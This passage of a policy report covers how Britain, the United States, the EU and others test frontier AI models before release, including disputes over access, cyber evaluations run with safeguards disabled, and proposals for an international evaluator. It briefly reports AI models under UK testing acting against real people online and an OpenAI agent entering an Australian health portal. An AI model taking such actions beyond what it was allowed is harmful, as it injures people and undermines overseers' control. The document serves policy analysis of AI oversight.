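Britain and Canada treat the three differently in an agreement they renewed in October 2026. They promise regular exchanges on evaluation methods, according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. They will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They agree only to "explore" coordinated evaluations, and they do not promise each other access to models,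 which neither could provide without the developers.

Allies that receive intelligence through secure channels normally need the originating country's permission to pass it on. If the NSA gave UK AISI a classified score, British officials could use it to protect their own networks but would need American consent before using it to warn a hospital.

### The request to test in America first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official told Politico the United States went first "because they're American companies"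 and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic's announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the government to add international partners. In a September letter, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had the model. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request, but the company declined to comment, so outsiders don't know whether it acted on ONCD's instructions or its own judgement.

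OpenAI, in contrast, had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its September launch. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official's claim about "every" model, because OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the American review, and US testers may have finished first.

There is a reasonable case for the US government going first. Each additional group that holds a model with its safeguards off is another target for thieves. UK AISI's accident in July, when models under test acted against real people on the open internet, would make a cautious official more nervous. If a new model can find flaws in American government networks, the people who run those networks would want to know before a foreign agency does, even a friendly one.

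The harm to Britain depends on how long before release the model is ready for testing. Suppose a developer has a model ready five weeks before release, as in the invented evaluation. If US agencies use their full 30 days, UK AISI has five days left for a test that took three weeks, and would probably finish after British companies had begun using the model. British networks have flaws too, and securing American systems first leaves less time to fix them. The two governments could avoid most of this harm by testing at the same time, if UK AISI promised to report any flaw in American systems privately.

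The British government played the matter down, saying in a statement quoted by Business Standard that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". The timing was awkward because Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and UK AISI as a leader in safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

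#### What has happened since

The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October report in The Telegraph that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list them all, which left open whether Mythos 5.1 was included. It adds that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

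Narayan credited conversations with the US government and did not describe a binding agreement. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

So far the access seems real, at least for OpenAI's models. On 1 December UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on "Zero Energy", the institute's hardest simulated network. It has stronger security than the 32-step network and, unlike that network, no route that the designers deliberately left open. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The testers had disabled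 the models' cyber safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove a model could evade a capable security team.

The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that, according to OpenAI, UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It put the model's time on the cyber test at 5 hours and 18 minutes and the computing cost at about $50. The findings came out about two weeks after the model went on sale, so the pre-release test gave an early warning to the British government but not to the public.

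### What two testers can learn from each other

The United States and Britain cooperated much more closely in late 2024. Their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both. The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests and compared each model with others already on the market.

The two institutes got different results when they tested o1's hacking ability. The American testers gave it 40 public problems, and it solved 45 percent, against 35 percent for the best comparison model. The British testers used 47 problems, most of them private. On the problems they rated as suitable for a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36 percent, and the best comparison model solved 46 percent. Whether a reader thought o1 was ahead of other models at hacking would have depended on which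 result they saw.

The institutes may have reached different results without either making a mistake. The gap in the American results was four problems out of 40, which could easily be luck. The three problems that only o1 solved all involved cryptography, so o1 may have been unusually good at cryptography and ordinary at the rest. A government that received only one institute's results could have been too confident in either direction, which is a practical argument against letting one country test for everybody.

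The cooperation outlasted the change of president. NIST (2025) reported in September 2025 that CAISI had worked with UK AISI to find security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had described the resulting improvements. The two institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, after the June order. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) still listed CAISI as a partner of UK AISI. The September request therefore interrupted British access to American models without ending the institutes' technical cooperation.

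### The international network

In November 2024, testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

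The network has run three joint exercises. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They examined its academic knowledge, whether it invented answers, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how each institute ran the same test could change the score. The second exercise, in February 2025, compared safeguards across ten languages.

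The network's third joint testing exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants mainly wanted to work out how to test agents consistently, not to rank the models. Nine of the ten members took part, all but the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's list.

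In all three exercises, the members shared methods, which carry the least risk, and avoided most arguments over secrecy by using public models and tests. That made cooperation easy but limited what the members could learn. Kenya's testers gained a better way to run an evaluation, but no access to an unreleased American model or to a British finding about one.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. After a later meeting in Seoul, the network published a document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Members also help each other outside the exercises. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that a UK AISI official visited Australia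 to meet government leaders in 2025, and that Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year.

### The European Union's legal route

Britain depends on developers' goodwill, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra legal duties on companies that sell a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and the Act presumes that one poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

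Developers that sign a July 2025 code of practice give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and test results around the time of release. They must also send an initial report within two days of learning that a model was involved in serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Australia had no such deadline when OpenAI's agent entered its health portal, and the Australian government later called the disclosure inadequate.

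Most of this information does not reach the public. The Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without one, the AI Office could hold a detailed report on an American model and be unable to show it to UK AISI. The AI Office also could not expect the developer to hand over anything the NSA had classified, since disclosing it would be a crime under American law.

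The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. It may evaluate a model when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. If the results are bad, it can order safeguards or remove the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

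The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). That is plausible for models on sale in Europe, but the Act is much weaker on a model like Mythos 5.1, which its developer offers only to American organisations, because most duties depend on the model entering the European market. European officials would have little legal power over the developer in the weeks when early warning is most useful.

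#### A taskforce for standards

European law requires evaluations but does not settle what makes one good. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed a group of vetted independent researchers to write the standards and keep them current. It could sit within the Act's scientific panel or its advisory forum. They want an evaluation to have four qualities:

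- Internal validity: the score reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, such as the wording of a question.
- External validity: the result says something about what the model would do in real use. A test of safeguards fails here if users can cheaply remove them.
- Reproducibility: another team with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results.
- Portability: a different institution can run the test on its own equipment without rebuilding it.

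These would help with the disagreement over o1, because testers in one country could run another's problems and find out whether the tasks or the tools caused the gap. Reproducibility conflicts with secrecy, though. Paskov and colleagues ask for the "secure release" of test data and code, which could mean giving them only to other qualified testers. They also warn that rigid standards can do harm in a field that changes this quickly. Zero Energy is a good example of that speed, since UK AISI had expected the test to last for months.

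In 2024 only the EU could require such evaluations. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced a planned law that would require frontier AI companies operating in Australia to allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The plan has no start date yet and does not define which models it covers. A developer may also prefer to leave a market of Australia's size, or release its models there late, rather than comply.

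### An international evaluator

If several countries require their own tests, a developer may have to arrange the same access with each of them. A shared evaluator could do the work once, which matters because good testers are scarce and hard tests are expensive to build and may soon be obsolete. Member countries that could never afford their own institute would get a finding they had some reason to trust, and their banks and hospitals could act on it. A single evaluator might also improve security, since unrestricted models would be easier to steal if ten national teams had them.

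The main objection is leakage. Staff from many countries would see the tasks, and some might pass them to a developer or an intelligence service in their own country. A member that learned of a flaw in widely used software could exploit it before it was fixed. Governments would also keep their best secrets to themselves. The United States would not give nuclear weapons questions to an international team, and the NSA is unlikely to contribute tasks copied from foreign hackers. The shared evaluator would therefore be weakest on the dangers where government testers have the greatest advantage.

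Loss of national control is just as serious. A state might not want foreigners to decide when its hospitals hear about a danger, or to publish a damaging verdict on its most valuable company. Deciding who can join would be difficult. If China joined, American officials would share less, and if it stayed out, the body would have no cooperation from the Chinese developers of several leading open models. A mistake by a shared evaluator could also affect every member at once.

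Most existing proposals avoid the hardest version of the idea. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which they wanted to become public eventually. Such a body would not need copies of the models. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the testing network with the UN's scientific panel of 40 researchers so that more countries have a say in what to measure. This arrangement would also mainly share methods.

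Others want governments to copy CERN, the European physics laboratory. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found that people use the name for five different ideas and don't agree on what the organisation would be for. CERN is also an imperfect guide for evaluators because its physicists can safely publish their results, while publishing the results of AI evaluations could help someone attack a power grid.

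Chemical weapons inspection is a closer precedent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons relies on national laboratories in many countries, which must keep passing proficiency tests. Inspectors send samples from a suspected attack to at least two of them, so no single government's scientists decide the result. Similarly, two or three accredited institutes could test the same AI model, perhaps in secure enclaves like the one Singapore's institute used with a Google model. Each would keep its own tasks private, and together they would report a verdict and any disagreement. This would preserve the benefit of the o1 comparison and limit how much any one member could leak, but it would reduce duplicated work less than a single evaluator would. The institutes would also need a way to obtain models, whereas chemical inspectors have a treaty that obliges almost every country to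 admit them.

Burnham has proposed a less formal arrangement. On 30 November he offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has also called for more international cooperation in testing new models. UK AISI already has the staff and the tests, so relying on it would be much quicker than founding a new organisation. But other countries would then depend on Britain for findings, and Britain depends on Washington and a few American companies for models.

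An evaluator without American support could still test any model that is on sale or free to download, as GAO did with chatbots, and as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. Smaller countries could start with such tests, since they need no one's permission to pool money for them and publish the results. But they could not test closed models before release, and even then only with the developers' safeguards on.
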